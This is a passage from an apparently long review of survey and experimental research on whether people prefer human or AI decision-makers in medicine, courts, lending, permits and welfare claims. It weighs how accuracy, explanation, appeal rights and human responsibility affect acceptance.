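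The clearest sign that involving AI can lower trust comes from medicine. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a 2026 survey of 524 people, 63% said they would most trust a complex diagnosis made by a doctor relying only on their own expertise. Another 27% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis first and then uses AI to confirm it, and 8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviews.

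In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's survey, diagnosis was also the task Europeans most wanted a human to handle without a computer. In earlier experiments, observers thought less of doctors who used automated decision support. Patients may see a diagnosis as a test of the doctor's own skill, whereas predicting refugees' job prospects doesn't test an immigration officer's skill in the same way.

Among people who did want AI involved, more than three times as many wanted the doctor to go first as wanted the AI to. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer, whereas one who starts from the AI's answer may find it hard to think of another. Patients may prefer the doctor to go first for that reason, or they may just feel that the doctor should be in charge. The survey doesn't measure how much using AI would reduce trust, because respondents could name only their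 favourite arrangement. Someone who trusted all three arrangements almost equally could have given the same answer as someone who would refuse to see a doctor who used AI.

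## Why do people want a human to make the final decision?

A patient who wants her doctor to decide on her treatment may think that a computer can't care what happens to her, that it will treat her like everybody else, or that it won't listen. She may also expect it to be wrong more often than the doctor. If she wants compassion, a doctor who reads the computer's advice can still provide it, but if she thinks the computer is usually wrong, she will see little use in its advice whoever decides. Most researchers who have tested these reasons compared a human with a machine, and only a few of their experiments include a machine that advises.

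### A machine without a mind

One idea is that people want a decision-maker who can think and feel, and believe that machines can do neither. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) is the best-known test of this idea. It reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited through MTurk. In most of the studies, some participants read about a human making a decision that could end or change a life, and others read about a machine making it. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make such decisions. In the surgery stories, either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decided to operate on a boy who would probably never walk again without the operation, which had a 5% chance of killing him. The table shows average ratings from six of the studies.

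| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, and the boy dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, average of a success and a failure | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Surgery, and the boy recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People still preferred a human when the outcome was good. HealthComp was rated slightly lower after the boy survived than the doctor was after the boy died, although the two ratings come from separate studies with different wording. Bigman and Gray conclude that people do not object to machines merely because they expect bad results. But participants were rating whether HealthComp should make decisions of this kind, and one success is weak evidence of how the next patient will fare.

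In five of these studies, participants also rated the decision-maker's mind. Bigman and Gray distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, a state committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while the computer scored 2.73 and 1.20. Bigman and Gray used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by another measured factor. Perceived mind accounted for about 60% of the gap in the parole ratings, mostly through agency. In both surgery studies, no significant gap remained after they took perceived mind into account.

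However, agency overlaps with competence. In the parole study, it included being intelligent, having foresight and thinking things through, so a low score could mean that participants expected the computer to make poor decisions. The descriptions also favoured the humans. The committee consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, whereas the computer was a machine that government agencies used for calculations and estimates. In the surgery and drone studies, participants rated the machine's mind only after saying whether it should decide, so some may have rated its mind lower to justify their answer.

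A better test is to change how much mind the machine seems to have and see whether people become more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray played 240 participants a recording of HealthComp, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or claimed in an expressive voice to feel. Participants thought the expressive machine somewhat more capable of feeling (1.95 against 1.14 out of 5), but they were not significantly more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional machine unnerved people, which cancelled out any benefit. The test was also weak, because few participants seem to have believed that the expressive machine felt very much.

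### The machine as adviser

Only one of the nine studies let people choose an advisory tool. Bigman and Gray asked 100 participants who should decide on the boy's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp, so 96 wanted the doctor to make the final decision.

Bigman and Gray regard the 32 participants who chose the doctor alone as a sign of how persistent the aversion is. The doctor could have ignored the recommendation, so these participants seem to have objected to the machine playing any part. But some may have had practical reasons, such as the urgency of the operation or the risk that a bad recommendation would sway a good doctor. Because each participant could choose only one arrangement, the study doesn't show how strongly anyone felt, and Bigman and Gray call it relatively inconclusive.

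In the 2026 survey on medical diagnosis, by contrast, 63% most trusted a doctor relying only on their own expertise. This doesn't show that aversion has doubled since 2018, because the later survey used a different question (whose diagnosis people would trust), a different set of arrangements and different participants. The 2018 participants had also never used a chatbot like today's, so their answers reflect what people then imagined a medical computer to be.

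### What happens when a machine seems to act for itself

Newer experiments give another reason to doubt that people would be more comfortable with machines that had more of a mind. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion was autonomous, meaning that it could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals. Others read that it could do none of these things. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel.

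In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated it about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale of having a mind. They were also more inclined to think that AI in general might harm people, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, although the effect was small in the largest experiment. Sentience increased perceived mind even more than autonomy did, but it increased perceived harm in only one of three experiments. People can therefore believe that a machine has more of a mind and trust AI less, particularly when the machine acts on its own initiative.

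Feeling more threatened did not make people want stricter rules. Autonomy had no effect on support for bans on advanced AI in any of the experiments. This may be because the story was about a single assistant, while the questions about bans concerned the whole technology.

Pauketat and colleagues did not ask who should make decisions, and Corion made no decisions about other people. Autonomy in their sense also differs from automated decision-making. Software that refuses a loan without human review applies a rule that somebody at the bank chose and has no goals of its own. A survey respondent who reads that a computer "decides by itself" might still picture something like Corion. Part of the resistance to automated decisions could then be a reaction to the idea of a machine with a will of its own, which few lenders or employers would want to install.

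### Feeling like a special case

People may also fear that a machine will miss what is particular about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called this worry uniqueness neglect and studied it in medicine. Their participants were less willing to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) points out that participants in five of the experiments knew that the human and the computer were equally accurate. Their preference for the human therefore fits the strict definition of algorithm aversion, which many studies cannot establish.

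Several results support the explanation. People who considered themselves more unusual than others were more resistant. Resistance disappeared when Longoni and colleagues presented the AI's care as personalised, and when participants considered care for somebody else.

Resistance also disappeared when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it. Uniqueness neglect would explain this, because a doctor who makes the decision can allow for whatever the software overlooks. But so would any of the other reasons, because the doctor can also show compassion, listen to the patient and correct mistakes. The result is good evidence that the machine's role matters to patients, but it doesn't show why.

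The finding that patients on average don't resist doctors who use software also seems to conflict with Bigman and Gray's finding that a third of participants rejected the machine even as an adviser. Both can be true if some patients prefer a doctor who uses software and others prefer one who doesn't, because the average can then show no resistance even though a sizeable minority objects.

Uniqueness neglect may explain why decision subjects want a human, at least in medicine, but observers must have other reasons. If resistance disappears when the patient is somebody else, observers should not mind a machine deciding, yet Bigman and Gray's participants objected strongly after reading about a boy they had never met.

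Two of the same researchers later helped develop a different explanation. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue that patients avoid medical AI partly because they find it hard to understand, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. Few patients could say how a doctor tells a harmless mole from a dangerous one, but the process feels familiar. On this account, a patient who prefers a doctor's judgement because she thinks she can follow it may understand it less well than she thinks.

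### A hearing before a human or a machine

Courts are a good setting for studying the wish to be heard, because hearings give people a formal chance to speak. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told participants about a man who lost his case in every scenario. In the first experiment, which had 1,710 American participants, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second experiment had 5,086 participants and covered only bail.

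The decision came from either a human or an algorithm. Half the participants read that John had a hearing, and the other half read that he didn't. In hearings where an algorithm decided, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The experiment also varied whether an outsider could follow the reasoning behind the decision. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

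Participants rated human judges as fairer than algorithms, by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. In both experiments, a hearing raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that an outsider could follow. In the bail experiment, participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

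Participants saw value in a hearing even when the judge was a machine, which is evidence against the idea that people want a human because only a human can listen. The hearing helped human judges somewhat more, by 0.47 points compared with 0.13 for machines in the first experiment and 0.36 compared with 0.23 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both favored human judges, so a hearing may help slightly more when the judge is human. Most of the evidence suggests that people want a hearing whoever is judging them, which is a reason to let applicants speak but only a weak reason to replace the machine.

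Chen and colleagues also estimated how much four factors contributed to the gap in the bail experiment. Whether participants thought John felt able to make his case accounted for only 2% of it, and whether the judge seemed to understand his perspective accounted for 12%. Thoroughness accounted for 27% and expected accuracy for 29%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check, since they did not control what participants believed about any of the four factors. Participants were also guessing at John's feelings, and someone who had been in his position might have cared more about having a say.

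The results for the three types of case count somewhat against the idea that people want a human to consider personal circumstances. The gap between how people judged human and machine decisions was not significantly larger for sentencing, where a judge has to weigh a defendant's character and history, than for arbitration, where the arbitrator only has to decide whether a camera lens has a smudge.

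Wanting to be able to appeal a decision is different from wanting a human to make it, and John could not appeal in either experiment. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's poll found that half of Europeans wanted a right to a human second opinion, and some of the Amsterdam landlords wanted a person they could argue with. These answers show that people value being able to contest a decision, but not whether they would accept an automated decision if they could contest it.

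### A brief look by a judge

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that only advises, which the robot court experiments had not included. In their two experiments, with 7,651 participants, the fairness gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the judge gave the recommendation very little scrutiny. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, similarly found that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much as they viewed human ones.

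Participants may have assumed that even a hurried judge would notice a serious mistake. They may also have wanted someone who could reject the recommendation, or who would be responsible if the decision was wrong. If they had wanted a judge to listen to the defendant or think about what makes the case unusual, a token review should have disappointed them, because a judge who barely looks at a recommendation has little time to do either.

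The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Black liberals may have been more worried that the recommendation itself would be biased, in which case a brief review would do little to help. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. A court could gain the public's approval by adding a review that changes almost nothing.

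### Performance or principle

An objection to automated decisions can be performance-based, meaning it depends on how well the machine does the job, or principled, meaning it would remain even if the machine did the job better than a person. The people who asked for human review in Pew's poll could have had either objection.

People seem to object to automation both because of how well it performs and on principle. Friis and Riley named their working paper on the American labour market, *Performance or Principle*, after this distinction. According to an article about the paper, *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, companies risk alienating employees and customers by automating certain tasks, even if AI can do them better than a human.

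Researchers can tell the two apart by stating how accurate the human and the machine are, varying the figures, and checking whether people still prefer the human. Bigman and Gray did this with 201 participants, who chose between the doctor and HealthComp for the boy's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose HealthComp.

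When accuracy is equal, even a slight preference for a human settles the choice, so the 7% doesn't show that opposition is strong. The 72% is more informative because it suggests that most people will drop their objection if the advantage is large enough. The remaining 28% chose a doctor who was five times as likely to fail. They might have objected on principle, doubted the figures, or thought that an average success rate was a poor guide to this particular boy's chances.

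Accuracy seemed not to matter when participants saw only one decision-maker. In another experiment, Bigman and Gray told everyone that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then described either a doctor or HealthComp as succeeding 75% or 95% of the time. The higher rate didn't significantly change the ratings of either one, so the result doesn't show that people object to machines however good they are. Participants probably found a success rate hard to judge without a second decision-maker for comparison.

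Longoni and colleagues also varied accuracy, in three experiments on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker implants. Participants compared a human provider with either a better human or a better computer, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed the results and found that participants had preferred the better computer every time, with averages between 4.64 and 5.97. Longoni and colleagues had concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better, but their results showed only that people preferred a better computer less strongly than they preferred a better human.

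Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. Patients weigh whether a provider is human against other things, such as cost and performance. Both sides therefore accept that accuracy can make up for the lack of a human. They disagree mainly about emphasis, but a hospital manager who read only the original conclusion might have decided that accurate software was not worth buying.

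People don't always believe what they are told about a system's accuracy. The robot court experiments described both the judge and the algorithm as able to predict risks "to a very high degree of accuracy", but participants still expected the algorithm to be right less often. An objection that seems to be about principle can therefore come from people's existing beliefs about performance. But when Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia allowed for these expectations, about 70% of the gap in perceived fairness remained. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants also found the machine less fair, though they did not expect it to be significantly less accurate. Doubts about accuracy are probably part of the reason people want a human to decide, but not all of it.

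Many people who object to software making the final decision may accept it if it is accurate enough. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly. A patient who switches to software as soon as it gets 81 right cares only about accuracy. One who waits until it gets 90 right will accept as many as nine extra wrong diagnoses per 100 to keep a human in charge. One who never switches has an absolute objection. Bigman and Gray's choice between 75% and 95% accuracy can identify people who refuse a very large improvement, but it can't distinguish the patient who switches at 81 from the one who switches at 90. To measure how much accuracy people would give up to keep a human in charge, researchers have to offer many combinations of accuracy and human control.

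## How much do people weigh accuracy against who decides?

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which about 9,000 American adults chose between decision-makers, human or algorithmic, that differed at random in how often they made mistakes. Roughly half the respondents considered who should decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial, and the others considered who should approve bank loans.

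Each decision-maker had three error rates. The court's were the share of defendants who committed a crime after being mistakenly released, and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants who were mistakenly jailed. The bank's were the default rate, and the shares of reliable white and reliable minority applicants who were wrongly refused a loan.

A computer drew each rate at random, from 10% to 50% for the court and from 0% to 10% for the bank. Respondents saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. About a third of respondents always chose between a human and an algorithm, while the rest chose between two humans or two algorithms.

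The humans and the algorithms performed equally well on average because their rates came from the same ranges. Respondents still chose the human judge about 54% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm, and the human bank manager about 52% of the time, 4.3 points more often than the algorithm.

### What a percentage point is worth

The table shows how many percentage points a decision-maker's chance of selection fell when an error rate rose. The "one point" columns give Bansak and Paulson's estimates for all pairs together. The "whole range" columns show those estimates multiplied by 40 for the court and 10 for the bank, the differences in percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates on offer.

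| | Court: one point | Court: whole range | Bank: one point | Bank: whole range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 44 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Minority false positive rate | 0.8 | 32 | 3.6 | 36 |
| White false positive rate | 0.6 | 24 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

Large differences in performance easily outweighed the preference for a human. The crime or default rate had the strongest effect of the four, partly because Bansak and Paulson split false positives into two rates. A court would lose 1.4 points for wrongly jailing one more low-risk defendant in every 100, whatever their race, compared with 1.1 points for a one-point rise in the crime rate. Bansak and Paulson also acknowledge that "crime rate" may have sounded more important than "false positive rate".

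Accuracy had almost the same effect at the bank as in court over the full range of figures shown, but the court's range was four times as wide, so each percentage point seems to have mattered four times as much at the bank. Respondents may have judged each figure by how it compared with the others they had seen rather than by how many people it would harm. If so, the experiment is a good guide to which features matter more, but it doesn't establish a fixed amount of accuracy that people would give up to keep a human decision-maker.

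Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm would win a majority of choices against an otherwise identical judge if its crime rate were at least 8 points lower. The correct figure appears to be about half that. They seem to have divided the 7.6-point gap between the judge's and the algorithm's shares of choices by the effect of a one-point change in the crime rate. This gives about 7, or 8 if the crime rate mattered slightly less when respondents compared a human with an algorithm. But respondents had to choose one of the two, so every choice the algorithm gains is one the judge loses. When the algorithm's crime rate falls by one point, its share rises by about 1.1 points and the judge's falls by the same amount, which narrows the gap by 2.2 points. An advantage of 3.5 to 4 points is therefore enough for a tie. By the same reasoning, a bank's algorithm would need a default rate only half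 a point lower than the manager's.

The correction may also overturn their conclusion that no improvement in racial fairness alone could make the court's algorithm as popular as the judge. They calculated that the improvement would have to exceed 40 points, the largest gap possible in the experiment. With the estimates in the table, the required improvement is about 19 points.

### Beliefs about the real world

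After the ten choices, Bansak and Paulson asked respondents whether humans or algorithms did better in the real world. In the court version, 33% thought algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% thought human judges were better on both counts, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. The bank version produced a similar split. The small overall preference for humans therefore averages over two large groups who disagree. Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

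If respondents had taken the error rates at face value, their beliefs about real courts should have made little difference. They seem to have relied partly on what they already thought, like the participants in the robot court experiments who doubted the algorithm's accuracy despite a description that praised it. Choosing the judge several times may also have led some people to say afterwards that judges do better. If people did doubt the figures, the 7.6 points reflect those doubts as well as any objection in principle.

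Respondents' choices also suggest that they cared less about fairness than they said. When asked directly about the court, 26% ranked equal false positive rates for white and minority defendants as the most important goal, compared with 20% who ranked low false positive rates first. But the gap between the two groups' rates had the smallest effect on choices. Eliminating a 20-point gap was worth about as much to respondents as cutting both groups' rates by three points. Even people who ranked equality first gave the error rates much the same order of importance in their choices as everyone else.

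Some respondents may have named fairness because they thought they ought to. Others may have overlooked the gap because they had to subtract one rate from the other to find it. Bansak and Paulson looked for signs of this by comparing respondents who took more or less time over the survey, and those with and without a degree. The effect of the gap was about the same in each group. Another sign of concern about race is that respondents gave more weight to mistakes about minority defendants than to mistakes about white ones, though this difference disappeared among Republicans.

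Participants held humans and algorithms to nearly the same standards. They did not demand more racial fairness from an algorithm than from a judge, despite years of news stories about biased software.

Bansak and Paulson left judges who consult an algorithm out of their experiment because they wanted to study underlying attitudes to humans and algorithms. Their results show how reluctant people are to replace a judge with an algorithm, but not how much accuracy they would give up to let a judge overrule it.

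### When an official does part of the work

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the work humans did. In December 2019, they asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing permit applications. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits that officials had little discretion to grant or refuse, and the other half considered permits that officials had a lot of discretion over.

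In each system, an algorithm made 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decision, and an official made any remainder. The systems also differed in the algorithm's accuracy, the cost of each application, whether applicants could appeal, and other features. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these features changed the chance that respondents would choose a system.

| Change | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
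|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm become unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human share rises from nothing to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Respondents gave much more weight to accuracy and cost than to the human's share of the decision, which had a clear effect only for visas. For visas, a 75% human share was worth about as much to them as four or five points of accuracy. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents seemed to like a 25% human share best, but the evidence is weak.

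The description of the human's role may have reduced its effect. An official "processes the application" in every version, even the one where the algorithm makes 100% of the decision. It is also hard to picture someone making a quarter of a decision, so respondents might have imagined an official who handles one case in four, completes one step of every case or steps in when something looks wrong. They might have cared more about a clearly described role, such as an official who reads every file and can overrule the algorithm.

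Horvath and colleagues expected people to be more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm when a human official played a larger role in the decision, but they found little sign of this. Perhaps respondents didn't count on the official to catch the algorithm's mistakes, or perhaps they thought the algorithm should be accurate even if the official could catch them.

In all three tasks, the right to appeal mattered at least twice as much as the human's share. This fits the Bertelsmann Stiftung's finding that more Europeans wanted a right to a human second opinion than wanted a ban on automated decisions. For a routine permit, people may not mind who makes the first decision as long as they can challenge it.

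### A doctor's final responsibility

Danish adults cared far more about keeping a doctor in charge than about accuracy. For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to imagine that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. In each of 12 tasks, they chose one of three AI systems or rejected them all. The table shows how much weight they gave to each feature.

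| Feature | Share of total weight |
|---|---:|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How the system performs compared with a doctor | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| Whether the hospital uses it for very severe diseases | 1.5% |

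Responsibility had about seven times the weight of performance. These weights depend on how much more appealing the best version of each feature was than the worst. On Ploug and colleagues' scale, a system was 3.8 points more attractive if the doctor was responsible for the decision, but only 0.6 points more attractive if it performed significantly better than a doctor rather than equally well. On average, none of the improvements offered came close to making up for the doctor no longer being responsible.

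However, the worst system described to the Danish respondents was as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce a worse one, and they acknowledge that including one would probably have given performance more weight. In the British permit experiment, by contrast, the least accurate algorithm got one decision in five wrong. The Danish respondents also read descriptions such as "somewhat better" instead of figures. One person might have taken "significantly better" to mean two more correct diagnoses in every 100, and another to mean 30 more.

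The result suggests that once AI is as good as a doctor, people care more about who is responsible than about further improvement. It doesn't show that they would accept worse diagnoses to keep a doctor in charge. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean making the decision or being accountable for it. Some respondents may have been happy to let the system choose the treatment if the doctor took the blame for mistakes.

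Younger people, city dwellers, people with more education and people with high hopes for AI gave performance somewhat more weight. But the differences were too small to change the ranking, and people who had recently been in hospital had much the same preferences as everyone else.

### Accepting more errors for a faster decision

People might accept a less accurate machine if it is faster. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025, *Nature Communications*) examined this trade-off for welfare benefits. In the first of its three experiments, 987 Americans considered an AI program that would decide claims one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks. The program would also wrongly reject between 5% and 30% more claims. For each combination of speed and error, participants rated their preference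 from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

About half of the participants, 506 people, gave their own views, and the rest guessed the views of others. Among those who gave their own, getting a decision one week sooner made up for a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. In a British experiment on Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes, a decision one week sooner made up for a loss of 5 points.

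These figures show which changes cancel each other out, but not whether people want the AI program. British participants gave a program exactly as fast and accurate as public servants an average rating of 45.4, slightly on the human side of the scale. If the program were one week faster but had an error rate 5 points higher, they would be about as reluctant as before.

Each week saved was worth about twice as much accuracy to the British participants, but it was also a quarter of their wait instead of an eighth, because their public servants took only four weeks. In both countries, cutting the wait by 1% made up for about 0.2 points of accuracy. The third experiment, in which 800 Americans chose between two AI programs, also produced a figure of 0.2. People therefore seem to have thought about the share of the wait they would avoid rather than the number of weeks.

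The accuracy figures are harder to compare. If public servants wrongly reject 30 out of 100 eligible people, "10% more" could mean 40 people or 33. Dong and colleagues told participants in the third experiment that it meant 33, but someone who read only the percentage in the earlier experiments might have taken it to mean either.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the American experiment and 5.7 in the British one. When the third experiment offered only AI programs, claimants gave accuracy almost as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. This is surprising because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

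Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, by 6.4 points in the American experiment and by 4.2 points in the British one, even though Dong and colleagues paid the British participants for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits before or knowing a claimant did not noticeably improve their guesses. British claimants, however, guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly. A government that relied on a poll of the whole population could therefore choose a faster and less accurate system than claimants want, and asking other people to imagine being claimants would not solve the problem.

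Some British participants were told that claimants could ask a public servant to reconsider a rejection. This made no significant difference to their ratings, whereas the right to appeal was one of the strongest influences in the permit experiment. The permit respondents compared systems with and without an appeal side by side, so its absence was obvious. The British participants rated only one arrangement each, and those who weren't told about reconsideration may have assumed that claimants could appeal.

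### Accuracy or an explanation

One reason to want a human decision-maker is that a human can explain the decision. The most accurate AI systems are often too complex for anyone to say how they reached a result, so people may have to choose between accuracy and an explanation.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this choice to two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing from expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. They considered three automated systems in four settings. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each.

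| System | Stroke | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In healthcare, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy. They felt that a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a matching kidney. They also heard evidence that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors made the diagnosis. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up.

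Outside healthcare, jurors saw more use for an explanation. A rejected job applicant can use it to improve the next application, and an offender can learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about bias in the data on applicants and offenders, and thought an explanation would help people find it. Accuracy seemed less important to jurors in recruitment because they doubted that a job always has one best candidate.

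Some of these results are uncertain because there were only 36 jurors. In recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses for the other cases were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not rejected applicants or offenders. The juries did not consider who should decide, since all three systems were automated.

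In one of the seven studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 170 Americans how important an explanation was for up to 20 uses of AI. Half read about systems that recommended something to a person, and half about systems that decided on a person's behalf. The median answer was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one. People seem to want an explanation even from an advisory tool, perhaps because they expect the advice to influence the result.

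When people didn't have to give up accuracy to get explanations, they wanted them almost regardless of how accurate the system was. In one study, participants considered explanations only slightly less important for a system that was right 90% of the time than for one that was right 60% of the time. But when Nussberger and colleagues made participants choose between accuracy and an explanation, the participants leaned towards accuracy, both in a sample of 112 and in a later one of 1,344.

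Participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but impossible to explain and one that was fully explainable but "not at all accurate". They leaned slightly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of the typical spread in their answers. The question favoured accuracy, because an explanation of a decision that is always wrong is of very little use. A choice between 95% accuracy without an explanation and 90% with one would have been a better test.

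In two healthcare surveys, by contrast, people cared more about explanations than about how well the system performed. Danish respondents gave explanations four times as much weight as performance. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explanations a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. About 42% of the patients said they wouldn't rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached a decision.

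The two groups may have differed because the Danes could ask for reasons without risking a worse diagnosis than a doctor's, while the jurors could get a full explanation only from a system that was less accurate than human experts. That can't be the only reason, because jurors could also have chosen a system that matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and hardly any did so in the healthcare cases. The jurors' five days of evidence probably mattered too. They had time to consider what a stroke patient would do with an explanation, while a survey respondent might want one simply because it sounds sensible.

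### When the machine really is more accurate

In one medical test, AI outperformed doctors by a much wider margin than the hypothetical ones in most of these experiments. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, so the physicians solved at most about 21%.

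A lead of more than 60 points is about three times the 20-point advantage that won over most of Bigman and Gray's participants, and far larger than the 3.5-to-4-point difference in crime that would have made Bansak and Paulson's algorithm as popular as a judge. If people responded to Microsoft's figures as they did to invented ones, many would probably choose the machine. The Danish results point the other way, since even a system "significantly better" than a doctor could not make up for the loss of the doctor's responsibility, although the Danes did not know how much better it was.

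None of these experiments compared the preferences of people who were told about a real result like Microsoft's with those of people who weren't. The polls don't test this either. Pew's surveys found the same level of discomfort with AI in healthcare in 2026 as in 2022, but this doesn't show that good results fail to change people's minds, because many respondents may never have heard of them.

Real figures may also be less persuasive than invented ones. Microsoft has an interest in its system's success, and a patient with a sore throat may doubt that a test on cases from a medical journal applies to her. Bansak and Paulson's respondents seem to have relied on their existing beliefs even when shown the error rates. Microsoft's figures also compare the system with physicians, so a patient can't learn from them how much accuracy she would lose if her doctor consulted the system and then made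 the decision.

Researchers could test this directly by showing Microsoft's results to a random half of a large sample and asking everyone to choose between a doctor alone, a doctor who consults the system, and the system alone. If seeing the results only shifted choices from the doctor alone to the doctor who consults the system, it would have convinced people that the system is useful but not that it should decide.

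## Which errors do people accept, and how much do the stakes matter?

A lender can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, without improving its software. If it raises the minimum credit score, fewer borrowers default, but it turns away more people who would have repaid. Bansak and Paulson's respondents took both kinds of error into account when they chose between decision-makers. Their choices don't show how many errors people consider acceptable, how people react when they have just watched a machine make a mistake, or whether people become stricter when a mistake could kill someone.

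### How many errors people say they accept

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, surveyed 3,086 people in a representative German household panel. Interviewers first asked about SCHUFA, the credit agency in the EU court case. Respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people SCHUFA would wrongly class as solvent, then gave the highest number they would accept. They answered the same two questions about solvent people wrongly classed as insolvent.

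The interviewers then asked about three other tasks: picking out suitable job applicants, predicting which offenders would reoffend, and judging whether insured people lived healthily. Half the respondents answered about a computer program and half about a human expert, such as a personnel manager, making the same assessment. The questions didn't specify who would act on the assessment, so the experiment doesn't compare automated decisions with advisory tools.

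Respondents thought about one in four of the algorithms' assessments was wrong, but the error rates they would accept were mostly about 5% to 7%. The table shows the gap between the expected and acceptable error rates for algorithms, in percentage points.

| Task | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding suitable job applicants | 17 | 17 |
| Predicting reoffending | 18 | 21 |
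| Judging healthy behaviour | 17 | 16 |
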